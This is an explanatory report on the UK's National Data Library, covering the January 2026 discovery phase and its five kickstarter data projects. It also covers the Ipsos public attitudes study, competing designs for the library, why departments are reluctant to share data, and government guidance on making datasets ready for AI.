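# The UK's National Data Library: the discovery phase, the five data projects of January 2026 and what followed

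## What the National Data Library is and what was announced in January 2026

The National Data Library (NDL) is a UK government programme to make data public bodies hold easier to find, share and use. Since June 2026, the name has also referred to the rebuilt data.gov.uk, a website that lists public data anyone may download. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the central team that builds digital services for government, runs the NDL.

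On 26 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then in charge of the programme, announced that it had finished the "discovery phase" and had launched five small projects, which it called kickstarters. The full list is in a progress update of that day, DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026):

1. A project on energy bills would explore whether connecting data on earnings, benefits and energy use could make it easier to identify households that need help.
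2. A project on long-term health conditions would explore whether services could share information, so that people repeat themselves less and find it easier to get or keep a job.
3. A project on adult social care would test whether a new digital service could gather scattered data about care and present it clearly to care providers, councils and researchers.
4. A project on legal guidance would explore how to turn legal data from the National Archives into a form that AI systems can use, with cheaper legal help for small businesses as the eventual aim.
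5. A project on weather would explore where data from the Met Office, the national weather service, could help businesses and councils plan, alongside AI tools and computing time.

### Where the idea came from

In one sentence of its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised a library to "bring together existing research programmes and help deliver data-driven public services", with strong safeguards. Gordon (2024), in *The new UK Government wants a National Data Library*, welcomed the pledge as a "brilliant aspiration, if built on solid foundations". She directs ADR UK, a partnership that has given researchers secure access since 2018 to the records government departments collect in their ordinary work. The idea was older than the manifesto. Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy*, a report from the election campaign, credits it to the think tank Onward.

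Some five months after the election, the journalist James O'Malley spent a couple of months asking people who should have known what the library would be. He reported in *Nobody knows what the National Data Library is (not even the government)* that none of them knew, and that at least three quite different proposals were in circulation. Onward wanted a body that would acquire public datasets, clean them and supply them for training AI models on government supercomputers. Gordon wanted secure environments in which researchers could analyse sensitive records. London's chief digital officer was building a city data library on a third plan, under which each organisation keeps and publishes its own data and the library is a central directory.

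The website that opened in 2026 is closest to the London plan. Its team links to data that public bodies publish "rather than holding it centrally" (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026, *The National Data Library*). The site is also narrower than ministers first suggested. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Commons in September 2024 that there would be "a library and exchange service", but GDS's *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) lists data exchange tools as out of scope.

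The idea became somewhat more detailed in January 2025, when the government published DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a set of 50 recommendations by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Seven of them, numbers 7 to 13, concern data. Clifford asked the government to identify at least five high-impact public datasets for AI researchers, decide strategically what data to collect in future, publish guidelines on releasing data for AI, and offer researchers computing power together with data. In the government's response, published the same day under the same title, DSIT agreed to six of the seven and partly agreed to the last, on licensing British cultural material. Its agreement committed it to very little, because for each of the six it used the same sentence, saying it would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation", with details to follow by summer 2025.

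The UK government announced over £100 million for the library in its Industrial Strategy in June 2025, according to its online roadmap for digital government. The sum is part of £1.9 billion that DSIT received for digital priorities across government. In January 2026 the department was still promising to "set out more details", with the date now given as spring 2026.

The five kickstarters are separate from Clifford's five datasets, though the two are easy to confuse, and techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, mentions them almost side by side. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), which reports on the plan's first year, gives two examples of high-impact datasets, a planned service for health research data and a store of curriculum materials for schools, and neither is a kickstarter. In the January announcement,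 the government acted more directly on other recommendations. DSIT published the guidelines on AI-ready data that Clifford had asked for, and GDS opened a survey, with a deadline of 28 February, on which datasets people wanted. The government also announced a pilot marketplace for licensing digitised cultural collections, with 12 institutions taking part.

### Open data, personal data and the phases of a project

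Open data, such as monthly rainfall by county, is data that anyone may use, usually free and under a standard licence, and that does not identify people. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person, such as a tax record, a benefit claim or a health visitor's note. A public body can publish open data on a website, but it needs a lawful basis to share personal data, even with another department.

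The NDL website is on the open side of that line. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reported that the library had only non-personal, aggregated data at its launch, meaning figures added up over many people. In October 2026, Stephanie Peacock, a minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which took over the library that year, described it in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), as an open data portal with over 80 new collection pages and more than 46,000 other datasets, most of which a visitor can retrieve without asking anyone. Household benefit records, which the energy project needs, therefore don't belong on the site as it stands. The name "National Data Library" covers both the public catalogue and experiments with confidential records, so a claim about one may well be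 false of the other.

Data linking is the matching of records that different bodies hold about the same person, household or place. The energy project concerns records of earnings, benefits and energy use. An official who can see only one of these cannot tell that a family on low pay also lives in a home that is expensive to heat. Analysts join the records using details they have in common, such as a reference number, an address, or a name with a date of birth. If a family has moved or a clerk has misspelled a surname, the match fails and the family may miss out on help. A false match is worse in some ways, because it attaches one person's circumstances to somebody else. *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026) describes the same problem for young children, whose records are often held in different organisations' separate systems.

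Metadata describes a dataset, including who published it, when, what area it covers and what each field means. Without it, neither a person nor a program could reliably tell whether a column headed "value" is in pounds or thousands of pounds. Metadata also determines whether anyone finds the data. Most listings on the NDL site arrive through harvesting, in which software collects descriptions from publishers' systems. According to GDS, the old harvesting system limited how much accurate metadata it could gather, which can make data harder to find.

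An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data from another. A gritting company's software could use one to get tonight's forecast for a single road without anyone downloading a national file. GDS found in its user research that many users of the site want data this way, but the site makes APIs hard to find.

Discovery and alpha are the first two stages of a government digital project. In discovery, a team studies the problem and the people who have it. In alpha, it tests possible solutions, often with rough prototypes. A working public service comes later, if at all. When DSIT said in January 2026 that discovery was complete, it meant that it had finished studying the problem through public attitudes research, expert reports and comparisons with other countries. This was an early milestone for a programme that had been in the manifesto eighteen months before.

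### How much the government promised

DSIT described the projects cautiously in the update. It said that four "will explore" and the social care project "will test", and it put nearly all the benefits in the conditional. It qualified its description of the care service with "if this proves workable". On the update's landing page, it described the projects as "designed to explore what works, capture lessons, and inform future decisions". Only the headings, such as "Enable AI powered legal guidance for businesses", are bolder.

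DSIT promised more in parts of a press release it published the same day, *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*.

| Project | Progress update | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bills | "Explore whether" connecting data could make households in need easier to identify | Data from three departments come together "so those who need energy bill support most, get it" |
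| Health conditions and work | "Explore how" services could work better together | "Exploring whether" closer integration can cut paperwork |
| Adult social care | "Test whether" bringing data together could help | A partnership "to deliver the new Get Adult Social Care Data service" |
| Legal guidance | "Explore how" to make legal data AI-ready | The same exploration, with a summary line that projects could "enable improved AI legal support" |
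| Weather | "Explore where" Met Office data could help | Researchers test new data formats, which "will allow" organisations to see how weather could affect them |

The difference is largest for social care, where testing whether something would help became delivering a named service. There is hardly any difference for the health project.

The two documents also differ on AI. In the update, DSIT mentioned AI only for the legal data and weather projects. It opened the press release by saying that better use of data, "including with AI", could make it easier to identify people entitled to energy support and to plan social care. Those are the subjects of two of the three projects for which the update doesn't mention AI. Further down the press release, DSIT wrote more cautiously that in "some projects" it was exploring whether AI could help.

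DSIT's legal project, announced in January 2026, was about supplying data, not launching an AI legal adviser. Making the National Archives' material ready for AI "could open the door" for AI systems to use it and for small businesses to benefit. That June, GDS explained in *Data maturity the foundation for AI ready public sector data* (2026) that it and the National Archives had chosen not to go straight to building a chatbot, since the largest AI companies were already working on that problem.

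Journalists mostly followed the press release. UKTN's *Government plans to ramp up deployment of public sector data* (2026) said energy data "will be brought together" with benefits and tax data, which the update had left as a question. Turner, in *UK Gov Reveals Plans to Reshape Public Services With AI*, reproduced the release almost word for word under a headline that claimed much more than the release did. Computer Weekly's *UK government's National Data Library works up steam* drew on the update but got the timing wrong. It said DSIT "has run five projects", which had in fact only just begun, and counted them as part of the discovery phase. Government Transformation's *GDS launches five kickstarter data projects to improve public services* was closest to the official text, describing "five exploratory kickstarter projects", but it also said the energy project "will bring together" the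 data.

Ministers were also inconsistent. In her foreword to the one-year report on the Action Plan, Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, wrote that the library "is unlocking" high-value data. Two pages later, the report says the government has "begun to unlock" it. The progress update is the most reliable guide to what DSIT had committed itself to, because it describes each project in full and is the only one of these texts that consistently separates the work from its hoped-for benefit.

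### The Cambridge supercomputer

The government also announced that day that it would expand supercomputing capacity at the University of Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. This investment is separate from the £100 million for the library. It is part of the AI Research Resource, a national scheme that gives researchers and start-ups free access to powerful computers. Cambridge's existing system, Dawn, had already supported over 350 projects.

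DSIT published two cost figures for the Cambridge supercomputer, and both are right. Its press release on the data projects gave "a further £16 million", to be combined with a new national computing resource paid for by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) gives £36 million. *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, a report in the student newspaper Varsity, breaks this down into £16 million from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI.

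The link with the data library is loose. Clifford had recommended pairing computing power with access to data, and the weather project was to consider "compute allocation" along with Met Office data. But the examples of such pairing in DSIT's update were in Bristol, in Edinburgh and at Genomics England, not in Cambridge.

### Chronology

DSIT's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026), the page for the library's outside advisers, incorrectly gives June 2025 as the library's launch date. The funding was announced that month, and the library launched a year later.

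- **January 2025:** The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan and agrees to most of its recommendations on data.
- **June 2025:** DSIT announces over £100 million for the library.
- **January 2026:** DSIT reports the end of the discovery phase and launches the five kickstarter projects.
- **June 2026:** The library opens as a rebuilt data.gov.uk, and the government adds a kickstarter on early childhood.
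- **July to December 2026:** The government breaks up DSIT, GDS and the library move to DCMS, and the advisory group closes in September.

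## What the discovery phase did and what it found

In the January 2026 update, DSIT lists eight pieces of work as the evidence behind the library. It commissioned research into public attitudes, talked to organisations in business, academia and the public sector, and read outside reports. It brought together departments' chief data officers, set up an advisory group, studied existing data-sharing schemes, evaluated data.gov.uk and looked at practice in Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and the Netherlands.

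In the update, DSIT described what officials had looked at but gave no results from any of it. The attitudes research came out separately on 15 April 2026, eleven weeks after DSIT had declared discovery complete and more than a year after the fieldwork. Most of the detailed evidence on the consultation, the existing schemes, data.gov.uk and the foreign models comes from outsiders, many of whom had their own designs to promote.

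### Public attitudes: the Ipsos study

DSIT hired the polling company Ipsos to find out how people would react to the library. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) describes ten two-hour online focus groups and ten 45-minute telephone interviews, held between 11 February and 5 March 2025 with 79 people in all. Four groups covered England, and two each covered Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ipsos put people from professional and clerical households in separate groups from those in manual work or on low incomes, because it expected class to affect trust. The interviews were with digitally excluded people, broadly those who make little or no use of the internet. Eight of the ten were 55 or older.

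Moderators began by asking what people thought the government already did with data. Most assumed that it shared a great deal. When told that departments share very little, the focus groups were surprised, some people were disappointed, and a few didn't believe it. Some of their own experiences suggested that data was shared, while others suggested that it wasn't. One person had lost benefits after HMRC, the tax authority, wrongly identified them as employed. Another had moved to a new doctor's surgery and found that it had none of their medical history.

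Almost none of the participants had heard of the National Data Library, and the name alarmed them. "At a library you can pick up any book you want," said one participant in England, who wondered whether people could do the same with anyone's data. A participant in Wales called it "a hacker's dream". The moderators then explained that the library could be a catalogue, which would help "authorised requesters" find the organisation holding the data they needed. Each organisation would keep its own data and agree the terms of access. This reassured people, but often only briefly, and many went back to imagining one giant database. Ipsos suspected that the name was why the misunderstanding persisted. The government kept the name and later gave it to a website that is open to everyone, which it arguably suits better than the idea the groups discussed.

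Participants cared most about who would get the data and why. They were most comfortable with public bodies and tentatively open to universities and charities. Ipsos found that they felt "significant opposition and wariness" towards private companies, because they expected companies to sell the data on and thought them less accountable than a government that has to face voters. A small number could see benefits for the economy. Ipsos and DSIT wrote three hypothetical scenarios for the groups. In one, technology firms got licences to use detailed maps of towns. In another, firms building AI tools for marking got education data, and participants worried that such tools would replace teachers and that richer schools would gain most. In the remaining scenario, government analysts would use anonymised records linked across departments.

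DSIT published the study on a web page, *National Data Library report* (2026), with a four-point summary. In it, DSIT accurately reports that participants are "broadly open to the idea" and want strict access controls, but leaves out their opposition to companies. Participants liked supplying data to firms least, even though this is one of the programme's main purposes.

This finding is hard to interpret because participants struggled to keep personal, anonymised and aggregate data apart. Their dislike of companies having "data" is therefore weak evidence of how they would feel about a company downloading rainfall figures. They also judged each use by its purpose, as did people in a larger, older study. For *Commercial access to health data*, carried out for the medical charity Wellcome, Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 2,017 people in 2015 and also ran workshops. A majority supported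 commercial organisations using patient records, provided there was a clear public benefit and proper safeguards. *The National Data Library and public benefit* (Tennison, 2025) accordingly concentrates on how sharing data with companies could return value to the public.

Participants wanted transparency about which organisations could see which data, and for what purpose. They wanted a short explanation in plain language, with the detail available elsewhere, and often admitted that they would probably never read the detail. They also wanted to know how they would benefit personally. Many in Wales and Northern Ireland doubted that the benefits would reach beyond England.

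They wanted a long list of safeguards: names removed from the data wherever possible, vetting of the people who use it, regular audits, deletion once a project ends, a right to check their own records, and a way to opt out. Ipsos observed that they gave little thought to how an opt-out would work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025) says that earlier changes to the rules on health data led large numbers of people to opt out, which made the records less representative and so less useful for research.

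Ipsos describes its study of 79 people as illustrative, not a measure of what the country thinks. It recruited people with a range of attitudes, so the split between the 44 participants who put protecting personal data first and the 32 who wanted public services to share it reflects how they were recruited, not how common each view is among the public. For proportions, Ipsos cites an earlier poll in which 35% supported sharing data between departments where it would improve services and 39% opposed it whatever the benefit. The government also runs a regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, whose fourth wave covered more than 5,000 people.

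Small groups can show how people reason, which words mislead them and whether an explanation changes their minds. The study is persuasive on the first two but weaker on the third, because participants had a paid two-hour session with a moderator to correct them, and people reading a leaflet would not. The groups also met about eleven months before DSIT announced the kickstarters, so the study did not directly test whether people want their benefit records linked to data on their energy use.

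### Secure research environments and earlier schemes

Participants thought of most of the proposed safeguards themselves, except the Trusted Research Environment (also known as a secure research environment), which several of the designs for the library depend on.

Sharing data has usually meant sending someone a copy. Once the copy has gone, the original holder can only hope that the recipient looks after it. In a secure research environment, the data stays on a protected computer system and the researcher comes to it, normally by logging in remotely. The process runs roughly as follows:

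1. The researcher gets accreditation, and a panel approves the particular project.
2. Staff link the records needed and remove names and other direct identifiers.
3. The researcher analyses the data inside the system and cannot download individual records.
4. Staff check the results before releasing them. They would stop a table showing that two people in a village have a rare disease, for example, because a neighbour could work out who they are.

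British services organise these checks around the "Five Safes": safe people, safe projects, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. A participant in Scotland liked the arrangement because "you're just allowing it to be viewed". Others worried that someone working from home could take screenshots, which Ipsos notes the system would prevent. Software cannot stop someone from photographing the screen, which is one reason the services also vet people.

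These environments suit research but are little use for running a service. An analyst inside one could find that low-paid families in draughty homes are missing out on help with their bills, but could not give a council the families' names because staff have removed them.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the best-known example, the Secure Research Service, with support from ADR UK, which had committed £105 million to improving researchers' access to government data. The ONS also built the Integrated Data Service to make linking datasets easier. In February 2025 the Integrated Data Service held more than 100 datasets, including linked census, tax and health records, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The institute considered the Secure Research Service limited in scope and the Integrated Data Service not yet able to operate at full scale, and said companies could make little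 use of either. Users could also spend months getting access to data very similar to what they had used before. At Discover-NOW, a secure environment for health data in London, demand rose after the waiting time fell.

DSIT said it had studied why existing schemes succeeded and what had held them back, but its update describes only successes. One is the National Underground Asset Register, a secure map of buried pipes and cables with data from more than 600 owners, which DSIT credits with over £400 million of economic growth a year. Another, Better Outcomes through Linked Data, joins Ministry of Justice records with those of other departments, police forces and public bodies in Wales. The largest scheme, the Health Data Research Service, is still to come. It has up to £600 million from the government and Wellcome for health data alone, several times the library's own budget. DSIT expected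 it to begin delivery by December 2026 and to be fully operational in December 2030.

A failure would have been at least as instructive. The Tony Blair Institute cites the failure of care.data, an NHS plan to combine patient data from doctors' surgeries, as a lesson in what happens when officials overlook public concerns.

### The competing designs

People outside government were also writing about the library while officials worked on it. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* counted at least 18 reports and blogs about the library soon after the think tank had co-published the Tony Blair Institute's plan. DSIT names five organisations whose work it reviewed: the Tony Blair Institute, the Open Data Institute (ODI), Public Digital, the Startup Coalition and Wellcome.

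Nearly everyone who wrote about architecture wanted a federated network, in which each organisation keeps its own data and the library supplies a catalogue, common standards and rules for access. This leaves no single store from which a hacker could steal all the data, and no central copy to go out of date. But the library then depends on hundreds of organisations to describe and maintain their data properly, and to be willing to let anyone use it. The main alternative was Onward's earlier proposal for a central body called the "British Library for Data". It was intended for "scientists and companies across various sectors", as a researcher at Onward put it in City AM's *Calls for a 'British Library' of the public's data grow*.

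Wellcome ran a competition for technical white papers with the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science, and an expert panel chose which papers to publish. *A Federated Architecture for a National Data Library* (2025), from the research programme DARE UK, proposed giving authorised researchers controlled access to sensitive data at scale. Health Data Research UK (2024) proposed a "secure, distributed ecosystem of environments" for health and social care records. *UK National Data Library* also favoured a distributed design, to deal with what it describes as thousands of disconnected databases. The Bennett Institute's *What the National Data Library should look like* (2025) introduced an Oxford team's "modular approach", which was meant to serve research, innovation and public services together. Most of the entries put researchers first, but the competition had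 asked how to make public datasets more accessible to researchers, so their agreement is weak evidence about what the library ought to be for.

*Delivering an effective National Data Library*, the entry from the non-profit Icebreaker One, argues that ministers had combined two different projects. Researchers want to study many records at once, usually without names, and can often wait, while a nurse or benefits officer needs one named person's record immediately. The technology, law and commercial terms differ, so a single scheme was unlikely to serve both. Icebreaker One chose research for its own design and asked the government to write down a tightly defined problem before building anything. This is probably the most useful criticism in the debate, and the later split between an open website and kickstarters using confidential records supports it.

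The ODI and King's College London submitted their main design as a joint entry to the same competition, though they are sometimes counted separately. *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (Meroño-Peñuela, Massey and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how publishers describe data than on where it is stored. It proposes that every dataset carry a standard, machine-readable description of its contents, licence, origin and known flaws. For data that isn't open, the description would also state who controls it and what it may be used for, so that software could do some of the legal checks people now do by hand. The paper treats researchers as key users and proposes joining up existing standards rather than inventing new ones. In separate advice to the government, the ODI suggested starting with a small but high-impact version of the library, then working out how to handle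 closed and shared data. It thought the most valuable public data was about individuals, and that public trust in how such data was handled was low.

The most ambitious plan came from the Tony Blair Institute. The institute ruled out "a giant data lake" and proposed starting with administrative data, the records departments create in their daily work. In the first six months the library would use mainly anonymised and de-identified records and build on the ONS and ADR UK collections. Over the next two and a half years it would open to more commercial users. Identifiable data would follow in years three to five, for uses such as personalised health care. Users would hold a "Reader Pass" that gave them access based on their training and track record, so trusted users would not have to apply afresh each time. A single committee would decide requests within two weeks. Those who abused their access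 would go on a "Data Offenders Register". The institute also wanted about 50 "National Data Librarians" inside departments to prepare the data.

Its economic case is weaker. The institute took the £5 return that ADR UK had reported for every £1 spent and applied it to ten new projects costing up to £200 million in total, which gives £1 billion. The new projects may not do as well as the ones ADR UK had already picked. The institute also gave a high-end estimate of £40 billion a year for the productivity gains from AI backed by good data. The OECD's policy database entry, *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026), gives the same figure without the words "high-end".

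Public Digital, a consultancy that works with governments, put public services first. A family applying for childcare support may also deal with benefits, housing and health services, and Public Digital's *Why the National Data Library could be a quiet revolution* (2025) argues that these services can only work together if they share standards and identifiers. It proposes modest first steps: teams from several departments testing links between records in controlled settings, new laws drafted with data use in mind, common identifiers, and published descriptions of what data exists. The kickstarters take a broadly similar approach.

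The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, saw start-ups and researchers as the library's obvious users. Its deputy executive director, Ali (2025), argued that public data helps start-ups compete because they rarely own large datasets and cannot afford partnerships with companies that do. Ali also argued that British firms would gain more from adapting existing models than from training the largest ones, and would need specialised data to do it. Ali's introduction focuses on who should get the data rather than where it should be stored, and calls for "quick wins" in a project that might take ten years. The coalition's executive director also co-chaired the library's advisory group.

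| Proposal | Where the data would sit | Which data | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onward | With a central body | Public datasets suitable for AI, with privacy protection | Scientists and companies |
| Tony Blair Institute | With its owners, securely linked | Administrative records, at first mostly without identifiers | Researchers and government, then more companies |
| ODI and King's College London | With its owners, under common standards | Open and protected data | Researchers |
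| DARE UK | In a network of secure environments | Sensitive data | Authorised researchers |
| Public Digital | With its owners, under common standards and identifiers | Data that public services use | Public services |

The discovery phase probably did not choose between these designs. The script for the Ipsos interviews, which began on 11 February 2025, already described the library as "an online directory" to data that departments would continue to hold. The Tony Blair Institute published its plan two weeks later, and Public Digital and the Startup Coalition published theirs months after that. In November 2025 the government awarded esynergy a £650,000 contract for a blueprint of a federated architecture, according to the OECD. A directory is also a large part of what opened in June 2026. Officials seem to have decided to leave data with its owners before most of the outside papers appeared,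 though the papers may have influenced the details.

It remained undecided for longer who the library's first users would be. The Bennett School (2025) in Cambridge pointed out that Labour's manifesto mentioned public services and research, the AI Opportunities Action Plan concentrated on private-sector innovation, and the government's blueprint for digital government promised both reuse within the public sector and data for users outside it.

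### Consultation, demand and the old website

DSIT did not say how many organisations it had consulted. The figure of over 200 comes from an OECD analyst's entry, which cites no source for it. The entry also treats the kickstarters as part of discovery and dates the library's announcement to January 2025, seven months after it appeared in Labour's manifesto, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it is right, it measures the effort put into consultation, not what the organisations asked for.

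A symposium at King's College London on 9 June 2025 gives a better guide to that. *Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit* (Worth, Gurumoorthy and Simperl, 2025) describes a "Data Wishlist" project that had gathered around 130 requests for datasets in health, education, the economy and the environment. The people who made the requests complained of slow decisions, complicated applications, poor descriptions of the data and too little computing power. Local authorities wanted data on free school meals and on what becomes of young people. Speakers felt that councils, civil society and individuals had been largely missing from the debate. The speakers, who worked with data for a living, unlike most of the people Ipsos interviewed, also thought "library" was a good name.

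DSIT opened its own survey of demand only when it announced that discovery was over. In the survey, on opportunities for public sector data, it asked "innovators across the economy" where better access to existing data, or the creation of new data, could help their work. DSIT said it would use the answers to decide which datasets to prioritise, so the survey was the start of the next stage rather than evidence for the January announcement. A survey like this attracts people who already know what they want. It can turn up a valuable dataset that officials had overlooked, but it can't show how common a need is, and it is a poor way to reach small cafés or parish councils that have never thought about government data.

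DSIT said it had assessed the range of datasets on data.gov.uk and how the site worked. Onward had earlier found that public data was too outdated or too hard to find for use in AI. In March 2026 the ODI released "NDL-Lite", a prototype that brings together more than 100,000 government datasets to test what the library might look like. Horton (2026) reported in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* that the prototype raised serious concerns about whether the data was ready.

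### Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and the Netherlands

DSIT did not say in the update what it learned from the four countries, but other writers on the library suggest why officials would look at them.

Denmark and the Netherlands give away their address data. Britain's equivalent, Royal Mail's Postcode Address File, is behind a paywall that campaigners call an "innovation tax", as Public Digital noted in its response to the January update. Anyone who wants to deliver a parcel, plan a bus route or match two sets of household records needs an address list. The Tony Blair Institute cites a benefit of 31 times the cost for opening up address data in Denmark, and suggested the British file as an early candidate for the library.

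Estonia's X-Road system lets one public body query another's database directly, without a central copy of the data. Each body's server encrypts, signs and logs the messages, so an auditor can later find out who asked for what. Icebreaker One cited it as a model for public services, though not for research. Britain has so far left this kind of exchange out of the library.

Singapore comes up less often in the debate. Speakers at the King's symposium praised its government-funded skills training, at a time when technology companies' salaries draw data specialists away from the public sector.

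All four countries give residents a personal number that public bodies use widely, which makes matching records far easier. Britain has separate numbers for tax, national insurance and health, and a website cannot make up for that. Public Digital wants common identifiers among the first steps, while the Tony Blair Institute leaves them until years three to five. Common identifiers would probably help link records more than anything else either organisation proposes, but they would also revive the fear of a single government database that Ipsos repeatedly encountered.

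The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) found that data strategies and standards are now common among governments, but that even countries with these foundations have trouble managing data quality, reusing data at scale and measuring the effects.

### Why departments do not share data

The discussion guide that Ipsos used quotes criticism from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog, of "a failure to deliver on data sharing and linkage across government". For *Rewiring the State*, Global Government Forum interviewed 12 permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in their departments. Several agreed that legal constraints, which officials often blame for this failure, are rarely the main obstacle, and pointed to perceived risk and the lack of clear incentives.

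The Tony Blair Institute points out that a department that hands over data takes on much of the risk if someone misuses it, while the benefit goes to whoever asked for the data. Suppose the tax authority shares earnings records so that another department can find families who need help. The other department gets the credit if the scheme works, but the head of the tax authority has to explain any leak to a parliamentary committee. Refusing carries almost no risk for that official, because the families who missed out will never know that the records could have identified them.

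The sample was only 12 people, only "several" of them gave this account, and the interviewees lead the organisations that decline to share data. Still, blaming the law would have been an easier excuse, and they did not use it, which makes their account more believable.

Legal barriers to data sharing matter more in some fields than in others. A public body often needs a legal gateway, a statutory power to disclose information to another body for a stated purpose. The Digital Economy Act 2017 provides one for research, but in February 2025 the Tony Blair Institute pointed out that this gateway did not apply to public authorities with functions in health services or adult social care. The Act also allowed departments to share data but did not require them to. Doctors have a separate duty of confidentiality, and the rules on using records without a patient's consent differ across the four nations.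 The Sudlow Review of health data, which the institute quotes, found many health professionals reluctant to share data because of the time involved and the possible legal liability. Even if a lawyer told them that sharing was lawful, they could reasonably decide that it wasn't worth the trouble.

Money and contracts are also obstacles. Someone has to pay to clean a dataset and keep it up to date, and Public Digital found departments covering the cost through paywalls, annual fees and API charges. HM Land Registry cannot freely share its own maps because of obligations to Royal Mail and Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. Other data is held in outside suppliers' systems, and extracting it is slow and expensive even for the department that owns it. Speakers at the King's symposium added that government bodies often fund data work project by project, so nobody may be left to maintain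 a dataset once the project ends.

If the permanent secretaries are right, better catalogues and clearer standards will make data easier to find but won't make its holders more willing to release it. The Tony Blair Institute proposed that the government indemnify departments against the legal and financial risks of sharing data responsibly. There was a precedent in the pandemic, when emergency rules and government-backed indemnities allowed doctors' surgeries to share patient data more fully. DSIT did not offer departments this protection in the January update.

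## What makes government data usable by AI systems

A department that agrees to release its data still has to put it in a form that software can read correctly. The UK government published advice on how to do this, *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI*, on 19 January 2026, a week before the kickstarters. Roughly speaking, data is "AI-ready" when its format, description, quality and terms of use let an AI system find it, read it and use it correctly.

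The library's team got the guidelines quickly and cheaply. A contract notice from the Government Digital Service (2026) shows that it hired the IT company Cognizant for £37,500 to develop them between 22 December and 9 January, about twelve working days allowing for Christmas and New Year. Cognizant's name appears only in a list of contributors, so it is unclear how much of the text it wrote. The guidelines show signs of haste. A footnote on turning text into numbers links to a news story about council tax, and one table gives two of the four main sections the same name. But much of the substance is older than the contract. The four sections, or "pillars", follow a framework from the ODI, which Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026) later set out for an academic journal in *An actionable framework for AI-ready data*. Officials added examples from interviews with public bodies and outside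 experts.

### Training, looking up and calculating

The requirements for a dataset depend on how an AI system will use it. The ODI told officials to distinguish between information retrieval, classical machine learning and generative AI, in one line of an appendix to the guidelines. For someone publishing a table, the uses that differ in practice are training a model, looking up facts and doing statistics.

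Developers train a model by running a huge number of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This requires many detailed records. A model can't learn to spot a fraudulent claim from monthly totals, because adding the claims up removes "the detail and variance needed for learning". Developers also need to keep the exact version of the data they used so they can trace a fault later. For personal data, the need for detail conflicts with privacy. The government's Incubator for AI found that stripping out personal information risked making the remaining data less useful. Synthetic data, meaning invented records with similar patterns to the real ones, can sometimes replace personal data.

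A trained model retains patterns from its data, not a file that it can check, so it may produce a figure that is out of date or wrong. Many systems therefore look facts up while answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software splits documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
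3. It gives those passages to the model, which writes an answer from them.

The Department for Work and Pensions built its internal policy chatbot, DWP Ask, this way. Lookups need current information, split into pieces that make sense on their own and each have a source and date. Totals and averages are often enough.

In statistical analysis, the system calculates from a table, usually by writing and running a short program. The columns, units and definitions have to be consistent, and the publisher has to mark any gaps. A program that misreads a column may still produce a plausible number.

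Publishing official figures on the web has not been enough to get AI systems to use them in their answers. The ODI found that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use for training, had collected 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk by April 2024. Yet models correctly cited the site's statistics in only five of 195 test queries. Those models are now old, and many current systems can search the web before answering, so the result is better evidence of what models learn in training than of what they can look up.

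### What publishers are supposed to do

Publishers should keep data at several levels of detail and document which level suits which use. The recommended structure has three layers: "bronze" for raw records, "silver" for cleaned ones and "gold" for summaries. Training an AI system requires bronze or silver data, while gold may be enough for a system that answers questions.

The guidelines give inconsistent advice on file formats. One passage lists CSV, a plain-text format that any spreadsheet program can open, as a suitable modern format. Another advises against it for complex or large-scale work and recommends formats such as Parquet, which also records the type of data in each column. CSV is probably suitable for a table of 40 rows but not for one of 40 million, and the guidelines don't give a threshold. They also advise publishers to prepare embeddings for text and images in advance. These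 may date quickly, because embeddings made with one model generally don't work with another. Many developers would also rather have clean text and make their own.

Metadata should cover who owns a dataset, its licence, how often it changes and how good it is. It should also explain the "business logic", meaning the rules and decisions that produced the numbers. For example, a fall in benefit claims might mean that fewer people are in need, or only that the department changed the form. The checklist at the end of the guidelines tests whether the user understands every field, knows what dates the data covers and where it came from, can see its versions and known faults, and has stable identifiers for matching records.

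Departments should measure the accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, validity and uniqueness of their data, and publish a plan for fixing the worst quality problems. Accuracy matters more than completeness, according to the guidelines. That priority is sensible only if the gaps in the data are visible and don't mainly affect one group. Some NHS research datasets come with notes on which groups they represent poorly, including notes on the limitations of models that analyse skin. How current the data must be depends on its use. Fraud detection may need real-time data, while monthly updates are enough for long-term planning.

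The guidelines recommend that publishers offer APIs as well as downloads. An API should let a program filter the data, fetch it a page at a time and keep within a limit on requests. The guidelines also recommend the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application query outside databases and tools. GDS later reported early evidence that MCP significantly improved AI outputs. Limits on requests matter more as automated traffic grows. The National Archives already sets them for legislation.gov.uk, its free website of UK law, which holds over 300,000 documents. The site's *Fair Use Policy* allows a user up to 1,500 requests in five minutes and requires automated programs to identify themselves.

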